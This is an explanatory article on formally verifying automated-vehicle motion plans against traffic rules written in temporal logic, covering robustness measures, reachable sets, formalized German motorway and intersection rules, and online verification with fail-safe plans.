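# Formal verification of motion plans against machine-readable traffic rules

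## What a motion plan is and what it means to verify one

Formal verification of a motion plan uses mathematical proof to check that a planned manoeuvre meets stated requirements before an automated vehicle carries it out. The requirements may cover only collisions or extend to a country's traffic rules. Engineers first used such methods on digital circuits and computer programs. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, a survey by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), describes how researchers in control and robotics later adapted these methods to moving machines.

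Suppose two cars are driving one behind the other on a motorway, both at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with 50 metres between them. The car behind is automated, and researchers call it the ego vehicle. It has to respect the speed limit, keep its distance, and cope if the car in front brakes hard without warning.

### From sensors to steering

Most automated vehicles divide this task into four successive steps. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as one car 50 metres ahead travelling at 30 m/s. Prediction estimates where that car will go. Planning chooses the ego vehicle's own motion, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of eight planning methods, presents the first three steps in the same order.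 Some systems replace several steps with a single trained network, which makes it harder to say what a proof refers to.

The planner outputs a motion plan, or trajectory. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a sequence of states over a planning horizon, each recording values such as position and speed. With one state every tenth of a second, a three-second plan contains thirty states. The planner computes a new plan many times a second, so the vehicle normally drives only the first part of each.

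In 2017 Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger, in *CommonRoad*, wrote the planning problem down as an optimization. The planner looks for the control inputs u(t) with the lowest cost (for instance, the least travel time or the smoothest ride) under these conditions:

- ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)): the state x changes as the vehicle model f allows;
- the area that the vehicle occupies stays inside the free road surface at all times;
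- g(x(t), u(t), t) ≤ 0: further constraints hold, such as speed limits or other traffic rules;
- the plan starts in the vehicle's current state and ends in a goal region.

A speed limit fits the third condition easily because one can check it at each instant separately. Rules that link different instants, such as a duty to restore a safe gap within three seconds, are harder to fit, and temporal logic is designed to express them.

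CommonRoad is an open collection of planning problems, and much of the research in this field relies on it. Each benchmark combines a vehicle model, a cost function and a traffic scenario under one identifier, so other groups can reproduce an experiment exactly. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, while others are made by hand because real traffic is seldom dangerous enough to be a hard test. The maps consist of lanelets, which are short drivable road segments with a left and a right boundary line. Lanelets joined end to end form a lane.

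### Testing, monitoring, verification and synthesis

People use the word "checking" for four different activities, and they support very different conclusions.

Testing means running a planner in many scenarios and looking for failures. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), for example, generates CommonRoad scenarios from abstract descriptions, lets an open-source planner drive the simulated vehicles, and records their states at every step. A crash in such a test is solid evidence of a fault, but even a thousand runs without a crash don't rule out one in the next run.

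Monitoring determines whether a single trajectory satisfies a given rule. The trajectory may be a recording (offline monitoring) or the drive in progress (online monitoring). Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues monitored more than 2,500 recorded vehicles against a formal version of German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). Most of their data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports 16.5 hours of traffic from six locations, with 110,000 vehicles. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out that drivers do not notice the drone, so the recordings show ordinary behaviour, though mostly at higher speeds.

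A monitor can also check a plan before it is driven. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) do this in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, and then modify plans that break a rule. However, the result depends on a forecast of the other traffic. If the forecast includes only the most likely trajectory for each road user, the monitor may approve a plan because the car in front is predicted to hold its speed, without checking the case in which that car brakes.

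Verification in the strict sense covers every possible execution of a system. Mehdipour and colleagues add that online verification, which runs while the vehicle drives, only has to cover behaviours possible from the present situation. In the motorway scene, these include every way the car in front could accelerate or brake within stated limits. This kind of forecast, called a set-based prediction, gives every place that another road user could occupy. However, verification needs an explicit model of the ego vehicle and its surroundings, and the proof holds for that model.

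In synthesis, an algorithm constructs a plan that satisfies the formula from the start. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Smith and Leahy (2026) contrast this with designing a plan and checking it afterwards. The usual exact technique encodes the formula with many yes-or-no variables, and its computing time can grow exponentially with the length of the plan and the number of conditions.

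### Rules as statements about time

A formula in temporal logic combines predicates, which are true-or-false tests on the traffic scene, with the ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". It also contains operators that refer to time:

| Operator | Symbol | Driving sentence |
|---|---|---|
| always | G | The ego vehicle stays within the speed limit at all times. |
| eventually | F[0,5] | The ego vehicle comes to a standstill within five seconds. |
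| once in the past | O[0,3] | At some point in the last three seconds, another car cut in. |
| until | U | The ego vehicle slows down until the pedestrian has reached the pavement. |

The numbers in square brackets are time bounds in seconds, relative to the present. Without them, a future operator covers the trajectory through to its end, and a past operator covers it back to its beginning.

Maierhofer and colleagues combine several of these elements in their safe-distance rule. The ego vehicle must always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds. The "once" operator expresses this exception. Without it, the ego vehicle would break the rule whenever another vehicle squeezed into the gap, however well the ego vehicle was driving. The researchers chose the three-second value.

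Three variants of temporal logic recur in the literature. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes only the order of events, so it can express that the ego vehicle slows down before it stops but not that it stops within five seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time bounds, and its predicates compare measured quantities with thresholds, as in "speed is at most 120 km/h". Lin and colleagues regard these numerical predicates as the only difference between MTL and STL, since MTL can start from true-or-false statements with no numerical comparison behind them.

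In standard LTL, a trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it, which gives an optimization algorithm no indication of how to improve a bad plan. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why planning research for automated vehicles mostly uses MTL and STL, which can measure the degree to which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula.

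Computer scientists designed LTL for processes that run forever, but a motion plan ends after a few seconds. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined what happens to familiar formulas on a finite trace, which is a sequence with a last element. "Always" then means "up to the last instant", and "eventually" means "no later than the last instant". On an endless drive, "it is always the case that the ego vehicle will eventually be in the right-hand lane" requires the vehicle to return to that lane again and again. On a finite plan, the same formula is true exactly when the vehicle is in the right-hand lane at the last instant, whatever it did before. But conditional rules such as "whenever the ego vehicle has overtaken, it later moves back to the right" keep a useful meaning on a finite plan.

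A time bound may also extend past the end of the plan, so the evaluation needs a convention for the missing instants. For "always", Lin and colleagues follow a common convention and count them as compliant. A three-second plan therefore satisfies "always keep a safe distance" if it keeps that distance for the full three seconds.

### Robustness: by how much a plan complies

Robustness is a number that expresses how far a trajectory is from the border between satisfying and violating a formula. Smith and Leahy set out the standard definition, which follows the structure of the formula:

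- For a single comparison such as v ≤ v_max, the robustness is the margin v_max − v.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values.
- For "always A", it is the smallest value of A over the time steps concerned.
- For "eventually A", it is the largest.

*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains the last two rules by treating "always" as a long "and" along the time axis and "eventually" as a long "or".

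Suppose the ego vehicle prepares to overtake where the speed limit is 120 km/h, and its plan has four time steps, one second apart.

| Time step | Planned speed (km/h) | Margin to the limit (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 12 |
| 2 | 115 | 5 |
| 3 | 123 | −3 |
| 4 | 118 | 2 |

The robustness of "always at most 120 km/h" is the minimum of the last column, −3, so the plan violates the rule, exceeding the limit by up to 3 km/h. If the planner lowers the third speed to 118 km/h, the margins become 12, 5, 2 and 2, and the robustness rises to 2. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the theorem that a positive value implies satisfaction and a negative value implies violation. A value of exactly zero does not determine whether the plan complies.

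The size of the number should be interpreted with more caution than its sign. A plan that exceeds the limit by 3 km/h for one second scores −3, and so does a plan that exceeds it by 3 km/h throughout, because the minimum reflects only the worst moment. The size depends on the units too. If the formula also requires a gap of at least 20 metres, and the gap at the second step is 45 metres, then the "and" compares a margin of 5 km/h with a margin of 25 metres and returns 5. Measuring speed in metres per second would change the result. Halder and colleagues list many alternative measures, including some that average over time and some that measure how long a violation lasts.

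### Reachable sets

A robustness value describes only one trajectory. To cover all the trajectories another car might follow, verification methods mostly use reachable sets. A vehicle's reachable set contains every state it can reach by a given time, given its model and limits. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for that period, and the verifier doesn't have to simulate each possible trajectory.

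The simplest model is a point mass that can accelerate in any direction, but never by more than a_max. After t seconds its position must lie within a circle of radius ½·a_max·t², centred on the place it would have reached without accelerating. With a_max = 10 m/s², the radius is 5 metres after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three.

In this example, which considers only motion along the lane, the rear bumper of the car in front starts at position 0 with a speed of 30 m/s. Its reachable set spans 25 to 35 metres after one second, 40 to 80 after two, and 45 to 135 after three. The ego vehicle's front bumper starts at −50 metres. If the vehicle's plan is to hold 30 m/s, the bumper will be at −20, 10 and 40 metres at those times. It stays behind the reachable set throughout, so the three-second plan is provably free of collisions with that car.

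The proof is correct, but relying on it alone would be unwise. In the worst case, the car in front has stopped at 45 metres, and the ego vehicle is five metres behind it, still travelling at 30 m/s. Even braking at 10 m/s², it would need 45 metres to stop. Researchers therefore also ask what the vehicle can do after the plan ends, and many have it keep a fail-safe trajectory ready, which is a verified emergency plan that leads to a state where the vehicle stays safe.

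For realistic vehicle models, the exact reachable set usually cannot be computed. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the true one but may be larger. For example, one could replace the circle with the square around it, which is easier to handle. Any plan that avoids the square also avoids the circle, but a plan that touches only a corner of the square fails the check even though no car could have been there. Such errors make a method more cautious but not unsafe, and they tend to grow with the time horizon. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a procedure that recomputes the set in finer time steps as long as computing time permits.

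### The plan, the planner and the vehicle

All of these techniques can yield a proof about a plan. Most of the disagreements in this field stem from the question of whether such a proof also applies to the planner that produced the plan, or to the vehicle that drives it.

A proof about a planner would have to cover every plan it could produce in any situation. Checking plans one at a time is far easier, and it works even when the planner is unreliable, provided the vehicle has a safe fallback when a plan fails the check. This is one reason the approach attracts people who work with learned planners, whose choices come from training rather than hand-written rules.

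Verification is also harder because the vehicle never follows a plan perfectly. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) verifies that a car in a CommonRoad scenario with six other vehicles stays safe while a feedback controller steers it along a planned trajectory, despite disturbances and measurement errors. To do this, however, the study replaces the original benchmark's nonlinear vehicle model with a linear point mass.

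Such simplifications can change the path a model predicts. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger compared three of the CommonRoad vehicle models in the same left-hand curve, at an initial speed of 15 m/s. The simplest model, which ignores tyre slip, produced the tightest turn, and the most detailed, with 29 state variables, produced the widest. A plan that provably stays in its lane under the simplest model could therefore leave it under the most detailed one.

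Verification relies on what the vehicle has perceived. If the sensors miss the car in front, the verifier may correctly prove that the plan is safe on an empty road, even though the plan could hit that car.

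## The case for writing traffic law as logic

A program can verify that a motion plan obeys the law only if the law is written in a form that the program can evaluate. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, argue that developers should write traffic rules explicitly and in one central place. They write that many rules now exist only implicitly, in fragments scattered across a vehicle's software. They also want formal methods to ensure that the vehicle follows the centrally written rules, since every accident caused by a broken rule would erode public trust.

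Maintenance is a practical reason to write traffic law as logic. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019) note in *From Specifications to Behavior* that many planners follow the rules using large state machines, which switch between hand-written driving modes. These take a lot of careful engineering and are hard to adapt to a country with different rules. Planners that learn the rules from data are also hard to adapt when the rules change.

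Learned planners also appear to pick up the rules poorly. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) is a simulation benchmark in which a planner succeeds only if it obeys the traffic rule under test and reaches its destination. Standard planners score between 2.9% and 9.0%. This is a good argument against leaving the rules implicit, although it doesn't show that formulas would do better. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that automated vehicles on public roads have repeatedly struggled to comply with the law, resulting in traffic violations, licence suspensions and fatal crashes.

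### Proof of compliance as a defence

Before turning to traffic law, computer scientists had translated other statutes into logic, notably the British Nationality Act in 1986. The work on traffic law began with the question of which vehicle is responsible when two automated vehicles collide. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff proposed treating the traffic rules as requirements on the vehicle. They argued that a vehicle proven to always satisfy these rules cannot be held responsible for a collision.

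"Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles" (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) uses rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their national codes. It covers only motorways, which have no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. It expresses the rules in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks every step of the reasoning.

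In Rizaldi and Althoff's scheme, the evidence comes from a black box in the vehicle, which records quantities that change continuously, such as position and speed, and others that change only at certain moments, such as the current lane and whether the brake lights are on. They represent the recording as a finite list of events, in which stretches of continuous motion alternate with sudden switches. A program cannot test a rule separately at each of the infinitely many instants in a stretch of motion, but it can work through the list event by event. For every rule, they aim to prove that the checking program returns "true" exactly when the recording satisfies the formula. They proved this for the brake-light rule.

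| Duty in the Vienna Convention | What the formula checks |
|---|---|
| Avoid damage to the road and to other road users (Article 7) | The ego vehicle never overlaps with a road boundary or another road user. |
| Drive in the rightmost lane if possible, except to overtake (Article 10) | Outside overtaking manoeuvres, the ego vehicle is in the rightmost free lane. |
| Adapt speed to road, weather, speed limits and other vehicles (Article 13) | Speed is below the posted limit. |
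| Keep enough distance for an emergency stop (Article 13) | A gap remains after both vehicles have braked to a standstill. |
| Brake only for safety reasons, and show brake lights (Article 17) | The brake lights are on whenever the ego vehicle slows down. |

Several formulas cover only part of the duty they represent. Rizaldi and Althoff found "visibility" hard to define and "safety reasons" very abstract, so their speed formula includes only the posted limit and their braking formula includes only the lights. For the safe distance, they assumed that both vehicles start braking at the same instant and equally hard, so two cars travelling at the same speed would satisfy the rule with a gap of one metre.

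The formula for avoiding damage is a problem for the liability argument because any collision between two vehicles violates it for both of them. Even the recording of a stationary car hit from behind violates the formula, because the two cars overlap. The formula therefore can't show who was at fault, and the argument has to rest on the other rules. The argument also assumes that liability depends on having broken a rule. If a law made the owner pay regardless of fault, a proof of compliance would be no defence. Althoff and colleagues put the claim more carefully in 2025, saying that operators can fully control whether their vehicle complies unless other road users break the rules, so responsible operators can avoid liability claims.

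### Overtaking under German law

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues formalise rules from the German road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO). They distinguish codification, which gives a legal sentence its logical structure, from concretization, which defines terms such as "overtaking" through positions, speeds and accelerations. In their experience, concretization is harder.

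They worked on the overtaking provision, § 5(4). In the official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), drivers who pull out must not endanger the traffic behind them. They must move back to the right as soon as possible, and they must not obstruct the vehicle they overtake. Rizaldi and colleagues codified these duties in LTL:

- G(begin_overtaking ⇒ safe_distance_to_rear)
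- G(merging ⇔ safe_to_return)
- G(finish_overtaking ⇒ safe_distance_to_rear)

To make "overtaking" concrete, the researchers identified four moments: the ego vehicle touches the lane divider, enters the left lane completely, touches the divider again, and is back in its original lane. For the meaning of "endangered", they turned to German case law, under which an overtaking driver may make a following driver slow down if that driver can do so safely. They therefore interpreted the duty as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle behind.

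They tested the formulas on a plan from an existing planner. The ego vehicle, at 60 km/h, overtakes a car driving at 40 km/h while a third car follows in the left lane. The plan satisfied the rules on pulling out and on obstruction but failed the merging rule, because at some moments the gap was large enough and the ego vehicle was not starting to merge. The two-way arrow in that formula allows no delay. With a one-way arrow (merging ⇒ safe_to_return) the plan passes, but the formula then forbids only merging too early. It no longer enforces the duty to return "as soon as possible", since a car that stayed in the left lane forever would satisfy it. The researchers suggest using STL, which has time bounds, to fix this.

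The study also contains a safe-distance checker that accounts for reaction time. Using Isabelle, the researchers proved that it accepts a distance if and only if an emergency stop by the vehicle in front cannot lead to a collision. This takes more than comparing the points where the two vehicles stop. Suppose that the ego vehicle brakes from 30 m/s at 10 m/s², and the car ahead brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², with no reaction time. Their stopping distances are 45 and 40 metres, so a gap of just over 5 metres would keep their stopping points apart, but the vehicles would collide while both were still moving. This is because the ego vehicle is faster for the first two seconds and gains 10 metres in that time. The checker uses a different formula in such cases and here requires a gap of more than 10 metres.

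Isabelle then generated executable code from the definitions. The proofs apply to exact real numbers, but the test ran on the rounded numbers computers normally use.

### Four steps from statute to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues, whose motorway rules appeared in 2020, developed this work into a general procedure. They argue that traffic rules are imprecise for a reason that does not apply to automated vehicles. Courts have to be able to decide cases with little evidence, so the law leaves them room for judgement. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it and can evaluate a precise rule. Their procedure has four steps:

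1. Extract the rules from all relevant legal sources. For motorways, these were the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and a legal commentary, together with advice from lawyers.
2. Restate each rule precisely in ordinary language, including the situations in which it applies. One provision may yield several rules. § 4(1) StVO, for example, regulates the distance to the vehicle ahead and also forbids hard braking without a compelling reason, so it became two rules.
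3. Define the predicates and functions that the rule needs, such as "is in the same lane" or "the speed limit here". Other rules can then reuse them.
4. Combine these elements into a formula in temporal logic that matches the restated sentence.

Lawyers can check the sentence from the second step without having to read temporal logic. The sentence also helps reveal mistakes in the formula. In the 2015 study, for example, Rizaldi and Althoff explain in words that the rightmost-lane duty does not apply to priority vehicles or to vehicles that are overtaking. But the printed formula applies the duty to any vehicle that is "not a priority vehicle *or* not overtaking". The "or" should be "and", because an ordinary car is not a priority vehicle and so would break the rule whenever it overtook.

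The 2020 paper contains a similar error. Its printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "*if* the vehicle is slowing down, then …", which is true whenever the vehicle is not slowing down. Under a literal reading, a car at constant speed would be braking unnecessarily. The published test results cannot come from this version, since almost every car would have failed. A proof assistant might not catch such errors, because it can prove that a program matches a formula without showing that the formula matches the law.

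### The safe-distance rule in full

Under § 4(1) StVO, the distance to a vehicle ahead must as a rule be large enough for the driver to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. BGN, a German accident insurer, calls this wording rather unspecific. Maierhofer and colleagues restate it as a duty to keep a distance that prevents a collision even if one or several vehicles ahead stop suddenly. After a cut-in, the ego vehicle has a fixed time t_c to restore that distance. They name this rule R_G1. In MTL, with "o" for the other vehicle, it reads:

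```
G( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o)
   ∧ ¬O[0,t_c]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) )
   ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )
```

The innermost part identifies when a cut-in begins. The operator P refers to the previous time step, so "cut_in now, and not cut_in one step earlier" is true only at the first step of the manoeuvre. The predicate cut_in is true only when the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, is already partly in the ego vehicle's lane, and is heading further into it. Because the "once" operator is negated, the distance requirement does not apply if a cut-in began within the last t_c seconds.

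Suppose that t_c = 3 s and a car crosses the lane marking five metres ahead of the ego vehicle. For the next three seconds, R_G1 places no requirement on the distance to that car. It would even permit the ego vehicle to accelerate towards it, which the plain-language sentence is hardly meant to allow. After that, the ego vehicle violates the rule if the gap is still too small.

A monitor evaluates R_G1 separately for every other vehicle within sensor range. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a large language model, reuses both the rule and its safe-distance predicate.

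### How the parameters change the rule

The predicate keeps_safe_distance is true if the gap is larger than

d_safe = v_ego · t_d + v_ego² / (2 · a_ego) − v_o² / (2 · a_o)

Here v_ego and v_o are the speeds of the two vehicles, a_ego and a_o are their maximum decelerations, and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the distance the ego vehicle covers before it starts to brake. The second is its braking distance, and the third is the braking distance of the car ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that vehicles ahead can brake harder than the ego vehicle. This assumption rules out cases like the one above, in which two cars collide although their stopping points are in the right order.

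In their evaluation, the braking limits are 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead, and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the formula gives 9 + 45 − 42.9, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, the first term grows from 9 to 30 metres and the result is about 32 metres. Other published assumptions lead to quite different distances:

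| Source of the assumptions | Braking limits (ego vehicle / car ahead) | Reaction time | Gap needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and Althoff | equal | none | more than 0 m |
| Rizaldi and colleagues | 8 / 8 m/s² | 1 s | 30 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 10 / 10.5 m/s² | 0.3 s | 11 m |
| The same, with a slower reaction | 10 / 10.5 m/s² | 1 s | 32 m |
| The same, with weaker ego brakes | 8 / 10.5 m/s² | 0.3 s | 22 m |

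All five rows are attempts to apply essentially the same duty, and the wording of § 4(1) does not determine which one to use. Whoever sets the reaction time and the braking limits therefore decides part of what the law requires.

Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal guide, explains that a human driver in Germany travelling at more than 100 km/h normally receives a one-month driving ban if the gap in metres is below three tenths of half the speedometer reading in km/h. At 108 km/h (30 m/s), half the reading is 54, so the threshold is 16.2 metres. An automated vehicle with a gap of 12 metres at that speed would provably satisfy R_G1, although a human driver at the same distance could be banned for a month. One can defend the shorter distance because a computer reacts faster, but that is a legal argument and not part of the proof.

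Other rules contain similar choices. The StVO allows drivers to pass a stationary or slow queue on the right at "slightly higher" speed and with extreme caution. The formalized version defines "slightly higher" as less than 20 km/h faster and has no predicate for caution. In some places the law already contains numbers. § 4(3) requires lorries over 3.5 tonnes to stay at least 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead on motorways when they travel faster than 50 km/h. That would be easy to formalize, but R_G1 omits it, so a lorry could satisfy the formula and still break the law.

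### Results on recorded motorway traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues applied eight of their nine motorway rules to the vehicles in the highD recordings. They left out the ninth, which concerns vehicles joining from an access ramp, because the recorded road sections had no ramps.

| Rule | Duty | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| R_G1 | Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| R_G2 | Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
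| R_G3 | Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| R_G4 | Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| R_I1 | Do not stop | 100% |
| R_I2 | Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| R_I3 | Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| R_I4 | Leave a lane free for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| All eight | | 36.56% |

The safe-distance result is striking because the test used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is generous to human drivers. A longer reaction time requires a larger gap, so the share of compliant vehicles could only have stayed the same or fallen. But each recording lasts several seconds, and a single moment below the safe distance counts as a violation, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of drivers always follow too closely.

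The speed rule has four parts: the posted limit, the limit for the type of vehicle, a speed at which the vehicle can stop within its field of view, and a speed from which it can slow down comfortably for a lower limit ahead. For the test, the researchers set both of the last two limits to 50 m/s. Only a vehicle travelling faster than 180 km/h could have failed them, so the 77.92% is weak evidence of whether drivers adapt their speed to what they can see.

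At most 1.83% of vehicles broke more than one rule. This is the difference between the sum of the failure rates for the individual rules (65.27%) and the share of vehicles that broke at least one rule (63.44%). Most drivers who followed too closely therefore did not also exceed the speed limit.

The three formulas scored 100% because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or reversed, and none was in the kind of congestion that requires an emergency lane. The emergency-lane rule has the form "if there is congestion or slow-moving traffic, then …", which is logically true whenever the condition is not met. The scores show that these formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but they are not evidence that the formulas would detect a real violation.

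Maierhofer and colleagues cite earlier work by Althoff and Lösch in which shorter reaction times allow an automated vehicle that obeys every rule to keep a safe distance and still fit in with the flow of traffic. They do not conclude that such a vehicle would disturb the traffic around it.

### Rules for intersections

In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff applied the same four steps to intersections in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They point out that mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, and that turning, reversing and joining traffic caused another 18.9%. Following too closely caused 16.1%.

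At intersections with traffic lights, the ego vehicle may not cross on red, or on yellow if it can stop before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about 24 metres, so a vehicle further away than this when the light turns yellow must stop.

Where signs regulate priority, the researchers give each approach a number for each direction of travel. Going straight along a priority road has the value 5, an approach without a priority sign has 3, one with a give-way sign has 2, and one with a stop sign has 1. The vehicle with the higher number has the right of way. If the numbers are equal and no traffic lights are active, the vehicle coming from the right goes first, under the German rule of "right before left". A separate rule requires vehicles turning left to let oncoming traffic pass.

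When another vehicle has the right of way, the priority rules let the ego vehicle enter the intersection only if it does not endanger that vehicle. The researchers had to define endangerment, and they did so using the area where the two paths cross. While the ego vehicle is in this area, it must not cause the other vehicle to brake, and the other vehicle must not arrive there within the next second. If the other vehicle goes first, the ego vehicle must stay out for at least another half second. These definitions draw on the StVO, a legal commentary and a decision by a regional court in Schleswig.

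The stop-sign rule is short enough to give in full:

```
G( passing_stop_line(ego) ∧ at_traffic_sign(ego, stop)
   ∧ ¬relevant_traffic_light(ego)
   ⇒ O( G[0,t_slw]( stop_line_in_front(ego) ∧ in_standstill(ego) ) ) )
```

The part before the arrow describes a vehicle that crosses the line at a stop sign where no traffic light is active. Crossing means that the line is in front of the vehicle now but not at the next time step. The part after the arrow requires the vehicle to have stood still, with the line in front of it, for an uninterrupted period t_slw before crossing. In the evaluation, t_slw is three seconds, the line must be less than one metre away, and any speed up to 0.1 m/s counts as standing still. A vehicle that waits for only two seconds before crossing therefore breaks the rule. The legal description that the researchers quote for the sign requires drivers to stop and give way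 but gives no duration, so the three-second value is another parameter that affects whether a vehicle is judged to have obeyed the law.

For the evaluation, the researchers used drone recordings of two German intersections with priority signs. Almost all vehicles obeyed the priority and left-turn rules, and about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule. The 90% overstates how well drivers behave at stop signs, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed one, so they complied by default. Some of the vehicles that did pass a stop sign rolled slowly across the line without stopping, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it. In simulated traffic with lights, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly because they stopped slightly too late.

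The researchers also built scenarios by hand for every rule, including one where a vehicle ignores another's priority and one where a vehicle drives through a red light. The formulas identified both violations. These scenarios fill a gap left by the motorway study, in which no situation arose where a vehicle could have broken three of the rules.

The intersection rules are considerably simplified. They leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers directing traffic, and they assume that the ego vehicle has an unobstructed view. They do not cover the StVO provision that lets drivers who cannot see enough edge forward carefully until they can. They also do not resolve the case where vehicles arrive from all four directions at once and each has another on its right. Under the StVO, drivers are expected to give up their priority where the situation requires it, and others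 may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with them.

### Larger collections of rules

Nine motorway rules and five intersection rules are a small part of German traffic law, although the researchers have published further formulas online. An industrial project involving a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems went further, formalizing 111 StVO rules for motorway driving and testing a selection of them on simulated traffic. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes an account of the project.

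Because many of the rules contain vague terms, the project team wrote two versions of each rule. One detects behaviour that certainly satisfies the rule, and the other detects behaviour that certainly violates it. For the safe-distance rule, a gap of 60 metres might be clearly sufficient and a gap of 5 metres clearly too small, with no verdict for distances in between. This avoids choosing a single threshold, but a planner has to satisfy the stricter version to guarantee compliance.

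All of these formulas took experts a great deal of manual work, and every country has its own rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* therefore proposes using large language models to derive machine-checkable requirements directly from legal texts, based on the vehicle's traffic scenario.

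## The case for certifying every plan before it is driven

A program can use formulas like R_G1 to judge whether a plan obeys a rule. Engineers could do this in advance by testing the planner on a catalogue of situations. Alternatively, in online verification, the vehicle checks every new plan while driving, in the situation where it will use that plan.

Supporters of online verification argue that no catalogue of test scenarios could be long enough. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) cites an estimate that automated vehicles need 440 million kilometres of test driving to show with 95% confidence that they perform better than humans. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the testing would have to start again after every major software change. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic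 Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) gives a distance of 7.99 billion kilometres for the stricter claim that a system's fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers.

Simulated kilometres cost less than driven ones, but there are too many traffic situations to simulate them all. Pek and colleagues describe a situation by 63 variables: four for each of ten other road users, three for each of five lanes, and eight for the ego vehicle. With 20 possible values per variable, there are 20^63 situations, or about 10^82. This number is only illustrative, since many of the situations would be nearly identical and the total depends on how finely each variable is divided. But even with ten values per variable, there would still be 10^63 situations.

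Positions, speeds and disturbances vary continuously, so even faster computers could not simulate every case. If only the extreme values are simulated, the number of runs doubles with each additional variable, and the runs still miss disturbances that change over time.

Online verification avoids the difficulty because it only has to cover what could happen from the vehicle's present situation.

### From crash probabilities to fallback plans

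In *Online Verification of Cognitive Car Decisions* (2007), Althoff, Stursberg and Buss computed reachable sets for an automated car and for the road users around it. The plan was safe if the sets did not overlap; otherwise, the program calculated the probability of a crash. To save time on the road, they divided the possible positions and speeds into cells and computed a Markov chain in advance, which gives the probability that a vehicle moves from one cell to another. Their example was a car steering around an obstacle while another car approached in the opposite lane. They assumed that the oncoming car would stay in its lane, as the law requires.

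A second paper by the same researchers, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques* (2007), also applied verification online, with imprecise data on the positions and speeds of other road users. But when a plan fails such a check, the car still needs another plan to follow.

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, verify each plan together with a follow-on manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stop at a safe place. The vehicle adopts a new plan only if the whole sequence passes. Otherwise it stays on the previous plan, which has already passed and also ends in a stop. The vehicle therefore brakes to a standstill only if it repeatedly fails to find a new safe plan.

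They tested the method at Robot City, a former steelworks in Pittsburgh, with a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had modified for automated driving. The car performed a double lane change at 7.5 m/s, 14 times on a stretch with potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle it steered around and two oncoming cars were simulated, because a failure could otherwise have caused a crash.

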